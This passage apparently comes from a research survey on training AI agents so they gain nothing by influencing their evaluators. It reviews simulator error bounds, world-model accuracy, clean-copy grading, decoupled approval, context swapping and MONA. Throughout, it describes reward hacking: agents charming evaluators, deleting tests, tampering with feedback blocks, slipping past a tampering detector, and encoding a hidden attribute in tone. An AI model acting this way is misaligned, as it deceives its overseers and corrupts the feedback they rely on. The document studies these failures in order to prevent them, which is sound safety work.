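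Lobel and Parr point out that the usual proof keeps counting new errors in runs that have already diverged. They instead track the overlap between the real and simulated state distributions, which is at least (1 − ε_T/2)^t after t steps. Within the overlap, only the reward error counts toward the bound. This gives a bound of 1.97 points for the 20-step task and 114 for the 200-step one. They also prove that their bound for discounted rewards cannot be improved, using a world that gives a reward of 1 at every step and a simulator that has a small chance at each step of falling into a state with no reward.

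Errors are typically much smaller than such bounds allow. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) tested a related bound for worlds without randomness on 525 combinations of world, policy and flawed model. The bound held in every case and was typically about 65 times larger than the actual error, but in the worst cases the error came within 0.1% of it.

Timor and colleagues also prove that random noise in the reward, if it averages zero, leaves the average training signal unchanged and only makes it less precise, which more runs can fix. A systematic bias that varies with the policy remains however many runs the trainer averages. Training with an erratic simulated evaluator therefore needs more computing time. An evaluator that is too generous after every action does no harm if the excess is always the same, but if it is too generous specifically after Charm,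 the agent learns to choose Charm.

For the lemma to apply to a path-specific objective, ε_T has to describe the altered world, where the evaluator follows its imputed course. If the trainer replays the same noise in both runs, this description has to include the joint distribution of the candidate's report and the default run's evaluator state. In the coin example, a trainer with the wrong model would measure an ε_T of 0 and still be off by 1. Drawing the evaluator's state afresh avoids this problem.

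### Why "every reachable policy" is hard to satisfy

The bound has to hold for the policy that training selects, which isn't known until training ends. A test on logged runs covers only the behaviour in the log. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the lemma that averages model error over the logged data, and this version needs an extra term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. A simulator fitted to Plain and Research runs may have an excellent test score and still be very wrong about Charm.

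Training also selects policies with the highest simulated scores, which favours those that the simulator overrates. Suppose 100 equally good policies have simulated scores with independent, normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 1 point. The simulator will overrate the top scorer by about 2.5 points on average, or about 4.9 points if there are a million policies. Real errors are not independent, but selection still favours overrated policies.

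*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the resulting trade-off. Allowing more policies brings the best available one closer to the true optimum but also raises the largest error among them. The paper suggests searching only among policies that take some random actions, because such policies are harder to tailor to a model's quirks. Giving less weight to distant rewards also helps. Both remedies may exclude the policy the trainer wants.

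The 2e bound also doesn't cover what happens to the evaluator. Suppose a simulator has a leak of k = 0.01 and no other errors. Research and Charm together score 7.54 in simulation and honest research scores 7.5, so the agent learns to charm every evaluator. Both are worth 7.5 under the true path-specific objective, so the agent loses no reward by charming. An accurate simulator with a tiny leak can therefore be worse for the evaluator than a crude one without a leak, and a trainer has to check for leaks separately from accuracy.

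### Optimal policies and trained networks

Everything so far assumes that training finds the best policy for the simulated objective. Everitt and colleagues say that their analysis concerns only outer alignment, which is whether the training process rewards the right thing. Inner alignment, a term they take from Hubinger and colleagues, is whether the trained network pursues what the process rewarded. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) makes a related distinction between instrumental control incentives, which concern optimal policies, and intention, which concerns why an agent chose its policy. The paper proves that both need a directed path from the decision through the variable to the agent's utility. But the utility in that proof is the agent's own, and training on a path-specific objective does not guarantee that the network adopts that objective as its utility.

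Training that ends early also leaves a gap between the objective and the behaviour. Charm scores 3 points less than Research, so an assistant that charms its evaluator in one run out of ten and does research in the rest still averages 7.2, which is 96% of the best possible score. An assistant that can do both in the same run could charm its evaluator every time and still score the full 7.5. To detect this, the trainer would have to measure how lenient the real evaluators had become.

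## How accurate are current simulators, and do agents exploit their errors?

Most recent measurements cover video models, games and survey answers. In all three areas, simulators do much worse on new situations and actions than on data similar to their training data, and agents trained inside them often learn to exploit the resulting errors. Fewer studies measure simulated evaluators, and no published study appears to test how well a simulator predicts the score an evaluator would have given without the agent's influence, which is what a path-specific trainer most needs to know.

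### Long runs and unfamiliar actions

*WorldProbe* (2026) tested ten public video world models, which generate video of how a scene changes in response to actions. Quality fell over long interactive runs, though newer models generally held up better. This decline is hard to measure because most action sequences have no recording of what would really have happened. *WorldCycle* (2026) avoids this problem by using sequences that should end where they began, such as turning a camera left and then right by the same amount. Any difference between the first and last frames is accumulated error.

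A simulator of a computer game can be compared directly with the real game, which can replay the same actions. *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (Kieto, 2026) trained a model to predict a game in which two teams of five heroes fight over towers, with 206 moving or fixed units. After 200 time steps, the model's average error in the heroes' health was 127.5 points, while predicting no change gave a smaller error of 104.9. For tower health, the model's error was 87.0, compared with 48.8 for predicting no change.

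Those figures come from games played by a policy trained inside the model. The model predicted the right number of tower falls on games like its training data, but 1.79 times too many on the policy's games. A simulator's accuracy figure therefore means little unless we know what behaviour it was measured on.

In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) varied how often the training data contained the actions that mattered. In their tasks, such as pushing a block to a target, a world model generates a video for each candidate action and a planner favours the actions whose videos end well. Regret measures how much worse the chosen action turns out than the best one available, scaled so that the best action scores 0 and a random one scores 1. Most training recordings showed one default action. Average regret was 0.13 when 25% of the recordings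 showed other actions, 0.26 when 5% did and 0.69 when 0.5% did.

More realistic-looking videos did not reliably mean lower regret. On one block-pushing task, Kim and colleagues found that the 22% of decisions whose videos most closely matched the real ones, pixel by pixel, had a regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest.

Tasks that are entirely new to the model are even harder. *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?* (2026) used two video models to generate videos of a robot doing unfamiliar tasks, recovered the robot's movements from the videos, and executed them. At most 0.4% of attempts succeeded. The same procedure succeeded 57.0% of the time when the movements came from real videos of the tasks.

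A path-specific trainer is partly protected from this problem. If the program runs the default forwards from a saved state, it only needs the evaluator's response to Plain, which the log may cover well, and not the response to Charm. But it still has to predict or obtain the report that follows Charm, and then predict how an uninfluenced evaluator would score it.

### Accurate predictions from the wrong model

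Imputing the evaluator's state requires a model that represents that state in some form, which good predictions do not guarantee. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on the simulated orbits of planets in 10 million solar systems. Its predictions of a planet's next position explained more than 99.99% of the variation. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which can be calculated from the masses and the distance using Newton's law of gravity.

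The force predictions were poor. A program that searches for a formula to fit them found a different nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. The same program recovered Newton's law from a model given the true masses, positions and velocities. The transformer seems to have learned many local rules for continuing an orbit rather than a single law.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. A model trained on sequences of moves often reconstructed the board wrongly, but the wrong board allowed the same legal next moves as the real one. A model fitted to an evaluator's past scores could likewise predict those scores accurately and still contain nothing that corresponds to leniency, in which case the program would have nothing to overwrite.

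Capable agents may need better models than this. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its choices reveal how its environment works. Their algorithm gives the agent goals that it can satisfy in either of two incompatible ways. The way it picks indicates which one is more likely to succeed, and enough such choices pin down the probability P of each next state. The error in the recovered probability is at most

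√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the largest number of sub-goals the agent can handle in sequence, and δ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent. If n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the estimate of a transition probability whose true value is 0.5 is off by at most about 0.11.

In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the average error shrank with n roughly as the formula predicts, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) adapts the guarantee to individual transitions, because real agents are good at some things and bad at others. The original proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state, but an agent can't see an evaluator's mood. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to cases where the agent sees only part of the state.

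If these results carry over to agents that work for people, an agent that is good at long tasks involving an evaluator will have learned a lot about how that evaluator reacts. It may know more about the evaluator than the trainer's simulator captures, which would help it find the simulator's mistakes. Richens and colleagues suggest extracting the agent's model and using it for safety work, such as avoiding problematic incentives.

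The extracted model would not be enough for a path-specific objective. It gives the probability of each next state after each action, but those probabilities generally don't determine the causal relation between two variables that change at the same time. If a report's quality and the evaluator's leniency change together, the designer can't learn from the model whether one affects the other, and so can't tell which arrows to cut. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that optimizes only for the immediate result of its next action provides no information about these probabilities. Training that removes long-term incentives may therefore also remove this source of information.

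### Tests that change one thing

A path-specific reward compares runs that may differ by a single flattering sentence, so a simulator has to respond to small changes that matter and ignore those that don't. *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of almost identical pictures that have opposite outcomes. For example, one picture shows a box just far enough onto a table to stay there, and the other shows it slightly further out, so it falls. A model passes if it generates the right outcome for both pictures, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time.

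The best of 11 video models passed 18.3% of the pairs. A model can score below chance by showing the same outcome for both pictures. Luo and colleagues also tested moving objects in equal steps, only some of which changed the true outcome. The video models changed their predictions about equally often on both kinds of step. A language model given the same pictures and answering in words changed its answer on 61% of the steps that mattered and 15% of those that did not, so the pictures contained the necessary information. When the prompt stated the correct outcome, the best video model passed 73.7% of the pairs, so much of its difficulty was in working out what would happen rather than in drawing it.

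Counterfactual questions ask for more, since they concern what would have happened in one particular run. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) gives a simple way to answer them for many physical systems. The program takes the outcome it observed and adds the difference that an ordinary world model predicts between the two actions:

outcome under a′ ≈ observed outcome + μ(a′) − μ(a)

where μ(a) is the model's average prediction for action a. If a hidden current has pushed a boat 3 metres east, for example, the formula assumes that it would have pushed the boat about 3 metres east on any other heading.

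On four simulated systems, this correction raised the share of variation in true counterfactual outcomes that the model explained from 38–46% to 86–96%. It was also more accurate than a predictor that knew the true simulator but not which disturbance had occurred. The correction fails when objects collide and when the disturbance changes how strongly an action works, as in a worn motor that delivers only part of each command. In two simulations of the second case, the squared error was about twice what it would have been if the program had ignored the observed outcome.

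People who differ in how easily they can be charmed pose the same problem as worn motors. In the running example, Charm makes eight in ten evaluators lenient who would otherwise be strict, and does not change the other two. With lenient as 1 and strict as 0, the formula estimates each evaluator's state after Plain by subtracting the average effect, 0.8, from their state after Charm. That gives 0.2 for evaluators who were lenient after Charm and −0.8 for those who were strict. The average estimate, 0.1, is correct, but the mean squared error is 0.16, compared with 0.09 for predicting 0.1 for everyone.

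Underestimating Charm causes a worse problem. Suppose the model predicts that Charm succeeds half the time, when the true rate is nine in ten. The formula then gives an average imputed leniency of 0.9 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.5. All the influence that the model failed to predict ends up in the imputed state, and an assistant that combines research with charm scores 7 + 2.5 = 9.5 instead of 7.5. A trainer could reasonably use this correction for physical disturbances in the robust state, but not for an evaluator.

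### Digital twins and real people

Companies and researchers now build "digital twins", language models that answer questions as a particular person would. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested twins of 1,784 people. Each twin's prompt contained its person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing they were to share an article.

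Accuracy in the table is 1 minus the average gap between a person's actual and simulated answers, as a fraction of the answer scale. The correlation measures whether people who answer higher than others also have higher simulated answers.

| Source of the simulated answer | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Language model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
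| Language model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Digital twin | 0.748 | 0.197 |

A correlation of 0.197 means the twins account for about 4% of the variation between people. The twins' mean answer differed from people's by 0.35 standard deviations on average, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from surveying only about ten people. The twins' answers also varied less than people's.

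Some of these errors would do little harm to a path-specific objective, since an error that is the same for every report doesn't change the ranking of actions. Weak predictions of individual evaluators matter less when the agent's work goes to a large pool of them than when one known person judges it, because the average matters for a pool.

The study measures accuracy across different people on one question, but a trainer most needs accuracy across different reports for one evaluator. Peng and colleagues mention an earlier study of twins built from interviews, which calculated the correlation across questions for each person and got a much higher figure. That measure is closer to what a trainer needs, but it could be high partly because nearly everybody gives high answers to some questions. A twin could reproduce that pattern without being able to tell a good report from a slightly better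 one.

The most important question is how well simulated people reproduce real people's susceptibility to influence. The nearest evidence comes from experiments that change something, such as the wording of a question, and measure the effect on the answers. Peng and colleagues report that an earlier set of digital twins reproduced only about half of the effects found in people, and that simulations with language models tend to exaggerate effect sizes.

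Both errors would matter to a trainer who uses simulated people to estimate how much leniency adds to a score and then subtracts it. An underestimate rewards charm, as in the earlier case of a trainer who infers quality from scores, while an overestimate discourages it. With an estimate of 6 points instead of the true 5, research and charm together score 6.7, against 7.5 for research alone. But an overestimate also rewards the agent for making its evaluators harsher than they would have been, since the trainer subtracts too much from lenient scores and too little from strict ones. The incentive to influence evaluators vanishes only if the estimate is accurate. A trainer who runs the default forwards and scores the report with an uninfluenced copy avoids this problem because there is nothing to subtract.

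There is little evidence on whether agents trained with simulated users work well with real ones. The best example is the shopping chatbot of Liang and colleagues, which learned from simulated customers and then helped 200 real people choose better products. Its training relied on simulated customers finding out how their purchases turned out, so it provides little evidence about simulated opinions. *PRISM-X* found that simulated users are more sycophantic than real ones, which is a reason to expect differences.

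### Agents trained inside a flawed model

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a world model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality. The paper proves that exploitability is almost unavoidable. If the available policies include every small variation on at least one policy, then any model that doesn't rank them all correctly must reverse some pair, unless all policies are equally good in the model or in reality. This remains true if the trainer considers only policies close to the best.

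Large reversals are easier to rule out. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the simulator never puts more than a fraction δ of the probability on the wrong next states. Then it cannot reverse a pair by more than ε points in both worlds as long as the agent's effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most

H = ½ [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ]

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, H is 11 steps. To reach 101 steps, δ would have to be 0.0001. These are worst-case limits.

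A reversed pair becomes a safety problem when the policy that the simulator overrates is one that influences the evaluator.

Kieto's game is an example of a policy exploiting a learned model's errors. The policy trained only inside the model, on imagined episodes of 1,400 steps, and then played real games against the opponent supplied with the game. Early versions won none. After changes to the rewards and episode length, one version won about a third of its real games from one side of the map. Further training then made it worse. In two runs, the policy repeatedly rose to about 30 wins in 60 games and then fell to between 0 and 8 within four to six updates.

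The policy collapsed because it had learned to stop fighting. The simulated game over-rewarded heroes for safely gaining experience, and the designer's reward penalised deaths, so avoiding combat scored well in simulation. Nothing Kieto measured inside the simulation, including the reward, was a good indicator of the collapse, but real kills and deaths correlated closely with real wins (0.84 and 0.82).

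Zhou and Zhang measured what share of a planner's failures on a simulated kitchen task came from exploiting model errors. They counted failures in which the chosen plan had a high predicted value but a low real one. The share was 31.5% for a model trained mainly to reconstruct its observations and 18.4% for the best of the other standard models. It was 9.7% for their own method, which trains the model to separate actions with different consequences.

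Agents do not always exploit simulator errors. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns in one fairly simple task, where a planner controlled a simulated two-link pendulum. The paper attributes this to the planner looking only a short way ahead and replanning at every step.

Agents can exploit a model judge too, as the chatbot did that Liang and colleagues trained on the immediate ratings of simulated customers.

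### How much the remedies helped

Kim and colleagues compared several remedies on the same tasks. The table gives average regret for three levels of coverage, the share of recordings that show something other than the default action.

| Remedy | 0.5% coverage | 5% coverage | 25% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| More simulated runs per action | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Giving rare actions more weight in training | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
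| 300 new recordings of rare actions | 0.44 | none collected | none collected |
| Penalty for uncertain predictions | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Cautious estimate from ten models | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Choosing among the first three remedies with a test of coverage and error | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.11 |

At the lowest coverage, the two cautious methods also had the 300 new recordings, so most of their advantage there comes from the data. Averaging more simulated runs helped little, because it removes only random noise. Extra weight helps only if the log contains some examples of the action, and it can add noise where the model was already good.

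An uncertainty penalty works when the model's uncertainty is high where its predictions are wrong, but often it isn't. On the block-pushing task, collecting 300 recordings where the model was most uncertain reduced regret from 0.73 only to 0.38, the same as collecting 300 more of the usual kind. Recording the actions that the log lacked reduced it to about 0.3. Similarly, if an ensemble of ten evaluator models learns from a log in which the assistant flattered only people who were already friendly, all ten will probably agree on the same wrong prediction.

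Retraining on fresh data addresses errors that appear only because the policy has changed. Kieto isolated this effect by training the same policy twice inside each of two frozen models. The policies trained in the original model won 49.0% of real games, while those trained in the model retrained on the policy's own recent games won 58.2%. Retraining also cut the error in heroes' positions after 200 steps from 22.8 map cells to 9.7.

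Retraining alone did not stop the collapses. Adding a penalty for moving away from the policy that had done best in real games so far, and removing the penalty for deaths, stopped them. With both changes, the policy reached 70.2%. Kieto tested one opponent, the runs of the full system used single random seeds, and the policy never won from the other side of the map, although the supplied opponent didn't either.

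Errors build up less in short simulated runs, and many systems simulate only 15 to 20 steps at a time. A path-specific trainer who stops runs early needs value estimates for the rest of the task, and these must assume the imputed evaluator, as explained earlier.

Fresh data must include new runs of the default action, or the simulated evaluator under that action will drift towards a charmed one. None of these remedies determines how to pair an evaluator's state in one run with the report from another.

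### Using these simulators for a path-specific objective

These figures are a reason to simulate as little as possible. When the assistant has actually written its report, the program can copy the report and simulate only the evaluator's response. No prediction then depends on another, and the trainer doesn't need a model of how Charm affects the report. If the evaluator is a language-model judge with no memory, the program can rebuild the judge's prompt, and the remaining question is how good the judge is.

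Replacing a particular person with a digital twin is much harder to justify. At a correlation of about 0.2, the reward would omit most of what distinguishes that person's judgement from other people's. A simulated average of many people is easier to justify for comparing reports that clearly differ in quality, if the trainer checks the comparison against some real scores.

Long tasks inside a learned world model are the riskiest use of a simulator. Kieto's system needed about 46,000 real games, mostly to choose which version of the policy to keep. Running that many real trials is possible in a game but usually not with human evaluators. Each real trial of a policy that charms people also exposes more people to it.

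In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) give an example of a proper test for a related kind of simulator. Their simulator models whole training runs to predict when a language model learning to code will start cheating on at least half of its attempts. They fitted it to ten runs of a small model and tested it on eight training set-ups for a larger model, none of which were used for fitting. The predictions had a median error of 11.3%, and the predicted ranking of the set-ups had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual ranking. Using the simulator to choose the order of training problems let the model train for 96.6% longer before it cheated that often.

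Nobody appears to have run a test like this on an uninfluenced copy of an evaluator. The test would compare the copy's scores with those of similar people who judged the same work without contact with the agent. It would report the error separately for work by agents that had tried to influence their evaluators and by agents that had not, because only the difference between the two errors would reveal that influence had leaked into the copy's scores. Nobody appears to have trained an agent on a full path-specific objective inside a learned world model and then measured whether it avoids influencing real evaluators, either.

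## When can uninfluenced feedback be collected instead of simulated?

A trainer doesn't need to simulate an evaluator if the agent has not influenced the real one. In the running example, a second person who never received the flattering note could grade the report written under Charm. Their score would be R(S(a), Z(ā)), the reward that a path-specific objective needs. Several training methods do something similar. Each cuts a different causal path between the agent and its evaluator, but context swapping and MONA leave open the path that Charm uses.

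### Running the grader in a clean copy

A program is the easiest evaluator to protect, because a trainer can save it before the agent starts and restore it afterwards. For an agent that earns reward when its code passes tests, the trainer can

1. save an image of the environment, including the tests, the program that runs them and the libraries they use;
2. let the agent work in one copy of it;
3. take out only the files that the agent was supposed to write;
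4. put those files into a fresh copy with no network connection and run the tests there; and
5. train on that result.

The agent's files are S(a), and the restored grader is Z(ā), where ā is a default in which the agent leaves the grader alone. This is the fixed-state rule, and it is almost exact here because a stored program does not change on its own.

Suppose a task has 20 tests and the agent's code passes 8. If the agent deletes the other 12 from its own copy, a test run there shows no failures. The fresh copy still has all 20, so the score is 8 out of 20 whether or not anyone notices the deletion. A monitor that penalises cheating has to detect the deletion, and Deng and colleagues point out that a model trained against such a monitor may learn to hide its cheating rather than stop.

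The fresh copy protects the grader only until the submitted code runs inside it. That code could end the test run early and report success, or replace the function that compares its output with the right answer. Similarly, charm written into a report can still influence the person grading it. The trainer can prevent much of this tampering by running the agent's code in one isolated process and checking the output in another.

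Services outside the saved image are a second gap. If the fresh copy relies on a database or package server that the agent could write to, the agent's actions can still change the grader, so the imputed state is not free of the agent's influence.

An agent can exploit leaked answers without influencing the grader. If it finds the expected outputs, it can write code that recognises each test and returns the stored answer, and that code will pass all 20 tests even in a clean copy. *MONA* says its own method would not prevent this hack. Tests that the agent has never seen would expose it. Flawed tests are harder to deal with because the clean copy contains the same mistakes.

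These gaps are a practical concern because agents interfered with their own grading in 2026. Deng and colleagues say that loopholes get harder to close in advance as training environments become more complex and realistic.

### Asking about an action the agent did not take

A trainer cannot restore a person to an earlier state, but can ask them about an action before it happens. The agent describes what it might do, and the person scores the description before the agent acts, so the action cannot influence its own score. However, the person has to answer before every step.

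Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, remove the wait. They train on approval, a score for how good an action is overall, including its later consequences. The agent can therefore maximise approval one step at a time. Their simplest algorithm, a version of the standard policy-gradient method, repeats these steps:

1. In state s, draw two actions independently from the current policy, one to carry out (a) and one to ask about (k).
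2. Carry out a, which leads to a new state s′.
3. Ask the evaluator to score k as an action in s. The evaluator may already be under the influence of a.
4. Use the score to make k more or less likely in future. The action a gets neither credit nor blame.

The guarantee needs the influence to add the same amount to the score whichever action the agent asks about. The observed score is then δ(s, k) + c(s′), where δ is the true approval and c is the distortion in the state that a produced. Write π(k | s) for the probability of choosing k, and ∇log π(k | s) for the change in the policy that makes k more likely. The average update is

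E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] × E[∇log π(k | s)]

Because a and k are drawn independently, the distortion separates into its own factor, multiplied by E[∇log π(k | s)]. That expectation is always zero because the probabilities must add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes others less likely. The distortion term therefore vanishes, leaving the update that an uninfluenced evaluator would have produced.

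Suppose the assistant currently chooses each of its three actions a third of the time. One of them, charm, raises the evaluator's score by 4 points on average, so a score requested at a random moment is inflated by an average of 4/3 points.

| Action | Average score if the agent asks about what it did | Average score if the agent asks about an independent draw |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.5 | 5.8 |
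| Research | 7.5 | 8.8 |
| Charm | 8.5 | 5.8 |

In the right-hand column, Research leads by the same 3 points as with an uninfluenced evaluator. The evaluator's state is in effect a fresh draw from a default case in which the agent follows its current policy, so the influence makes the scores noisier without changing the ranking. If the assistant charms in half its runs, the standard deviation of a score rises from 1.5 to 2.5 points, and the trainer needs nearly three times as many answers for the same precision.

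Using the current policy as the default also has the weakness described earlier, that any procedure comparing whole policies by their average approval will favour one that charms the people giving feedback. Uesato and colleagues found a subtler form of this in Q-learning. In their example, one action has a true approval of 1, and the other has a true approval of 0 but adds 10 to whatever feedback comes next. While the agent prefers the corrupting action, it takes that action and asks about it more often, so questions about it tend to coincide with the bonus. The action taken and the action asked about are drawn independently at each step, but they are correlated over training.

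The remedy is to weight each update in inverse proportion to the probability of asking that question. In 98 of 100 runs from random starting points, the corrected algorithm preferred the right action on more than 80% of steps. The uncorrected algorithm did so in 15 runs, and an agent that asked about its own action did so in none.

### The test in REALab

Ordinary simulators deliver the reward through a channel that the agent cannot tamper with. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a three-dimensional simulated world that has no such channel. A program encodes the feedback as the distance between two blocks in the world, and the agent learns from whatever distance it reads. Pushing one block corrupts the next reading, while pushing the other corrupts all later ones.

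Uesato and colleagues trained agents there to collect small apples worth 1 point each and then unlock a door to a large apple worth 10, which ends the episode. The approval scores came from a network that had learned the task with secure rewards and did nothing to discourage tampering. An episode counted as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
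|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure rewards, for comparison | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from training on approval one step at a time, which removed the incentive to seek out the blocks. Agents trained this way still tampered when a block lay on the way to an apple, but decoupling reduced this tampering. The best decoupled agent disturbed the blocks no more often than an agent with nothing to gain from them.

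The detector caught every episode of tampering by an agent it had not seen before. But an agent trained against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

These results average only two runs per method. In another task, the approval network penalised tampering, and all approval agents tampered in 1–3% of episodes, with or without decoupling. Decoupling therefore helps most when the evaluator cannot recognise tampering.

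### When influence favours the action itself

Uesato and colleagues think their assumption about the distortion is too strong for many real settings. Some violations do little harm. In an earlier example, a lenient evaluator gives every report a 9, so the distortion is not a fixed amount. Research still scores higher than Charm, although its lead shrinks as the assistant charms more often.

The dangerous actions, which Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing, raise the score specifically for questions about themselves. Suppose Charm persuades the evaluator that flattering notes deserve 5 extra points. If the assistant charms in a fraction p of its runs, a question about Charm scores 4.5 + 5p, which exceeds Research's 7.5 once p is above 0.6. The assistant would therefore learn to keep charming only if it starts above that threshold. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method can tolerate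 such actions if the agent seldom chooses them, but they have not proved it.

The question may also influence the person who answers it. An evaluator has to read a report to score it, and a charming report influences its reader whether or not the assistant has submitted it. Decoupling cuts the path from the action taken to the evaluator, but not the path from the question's text.

Evaluators would also have to judge actions without ever seeing the results, which may be harder than judging what happened. These experiments used no human feedback, so they do not show how accurately people could make such judgments.

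### Moving agents between environments

Context swapping lets a learner change its environment, but any later benefit goes to other learners. Krueger and colleagues train N learners in N copies of an environment and move every learner to a different copy after each step. If N is larger than the number of steps between rounds of selection, no learner returns to a copy before the next round. This cuts the path from a learner's action, through the environment, to its own later reward. The method assumes that the copies do not affect each other.

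One test of swapping used a game where cooperating loses half a point now and gains a full point at the next step. With swapping, the next learner collects that point, so cooperating raises a competitor's score and selection no longer favours it. In groups that had learned to cooperate under selection, cooperation fell to nearly the level of learners trained without selection. Among Q-learning agents, 10 out of 30 mostly cooperated without swapping, and none did with it.

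With 10 learners and selection after every step, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time, possibly because they keep reusing the same environments. If the rotation always runs in the same order, each learner gets its environment from the same neighbour. Once selection has filled neighbouring places with copies of one cooperative learner, those copies benefit from each other's cooperation.

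Similar problems would arise with real evaluators. Suppose 20 assistants rotate among 20 people, so each assistant meets the same person again after 20 reports. If an assistant charms someone and the effect lasts for 50 reports, the assistant benefits at two more meetings. If all 20 assistants are copies of one model, all of the benefit goes to the policy that created it, and a procedure that compares whole policies will still reward charm.

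Swapping also doesn't prevent influence within a single report. Charm raises the score of the report it accompanies from 4.5 to 8.5, and the assistant receives that higher score before it moves on. Differences between evaluators are another problem. Krueger and colleagues consider swapping unsuitable for the news simulation because the copies diverge, so the best recommendation in one may be wrong in the next.

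### Approval without waiting for consequences

MONA, the method that trained Gemini models on the coding and loan tasks described earlier, keeps the agent with the same evaluator but stops counting later rewards. At each step, the agent maximises

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer must give this forecast without seeing how things turned out. As explained earlier, the agent's control incentives then stop at the current step. *MONA* notes that they still cover the approval given at that step, so in the running example Charm would still beat Research by 8.5 to 7.5.

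A third experiment uses a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole for 1 point each. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. An agent that plans far enough ahead blocks the camera with one box and then scores twice. An agent trained on one step at a time, with approval that reflects the intended behaviour, delivers a single box as intended.

*MONA* also varied the number of steps the agent optimises over (its horizon). Longer horizons made blocking the camera more likely. When random errors made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with large errors some horizon gave good performance without hacking. However, adjusting the horizon does not reliably control safety. The paper constructs a small decision problem in which looking one step ahead earns 91 points and looking two steps ahead earns −91.

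### What the short horizon costs

If the overseer's forecasts were perfect, MONA would find the best possible policy. If the forecasts instead reflect how well an expert would finish the task after each action, the agent does at least as well as the expert and may do better. The agent misses good plans that the overseer cannot recognise as good. *MONA* gives the example of a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a blunder to top players until the game was over. Because of this drawback, the paper advised in 2025 against using the method on the systems of the time.

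In all three experiments, the reward MONA gave up came from hacking, so they do not measure how much legitimate reward it might give up. Both language-model tasks had only two steps. In the coding task, the researchers also told the model that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, and they think this changed how it explored.

*MONA* tried to recover the lost foresight on the loan task by simulating the remaining steps. A frozen copy of the model made the decision from the rewritten application, and the result served as the approval for the rewriting step. The agent again learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its text, because the frozen copy responded to the tone. Simulating an outcome does not remove an incentive if the simulated reader still reacts to everything the agent does, as it does under the ordinary-dynamics rule described earlier. A path-specific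 simulation would have to replace what the reader learned about nationality with what the default text would have revealed.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the exact approval in the camera task with simple learned classifiers that estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended or hacking behaviour. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes. In the results that came with the original code, agents trained using MONA with exact approval behaved as intended in 99.9% of episodes, while agents given ordinary training hacked in 91.5%.

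This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to hack. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most configurations only once. Longer training might restore the missing ability or bring back the hacking.

### Which evaluators still need a simulation

How much a trainer gains from simulation depends mainly on whether the evaluator has a memory and whether somebody else can take their place.

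| Evaluator | How to get a real uninfluenced score | What the agent can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Run a saved copy on the submitted files | The grading run, through the submitted code or shared services |
| Model judge without memory | Run the same judge on a rebuilt prompt | The judge, through persuasive wording in the work |
| Person judging once | Ask someone who has seen only the work | The reader, through persuasive wording in the work |
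| Person in a long relationship with the agent | Not possible for that person, but a comparison group gives an average | The person's habits, wishes and trust |

If the evaluator is a program or a memoryless judge, the trainer can run it in its default state, and simulating it would only add errors. The rest of the task may still need simulating. For example, if an evaluator charmed by the assistant gives it more time for its next report, scoring that report with a fresh judge removes the evaluator's bias from the score but not the benefit of the extra time. Adding MONA's one-step training would also cut this path, but it would reduce the assistant's foresight.

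When a person judges the work only once, the trainer can send it to a different person whom the agent hasn't influenced. This requires a second reading, but the score carries much more information than one recovered from a charmed evaluator. In the running example, reweighting needed 49 times as many Charm runs to match the precision of uninfluenced scores. A simulated reader takes less human time, so it makes sense when there are too few people to read everything, and the real readers can then check it.

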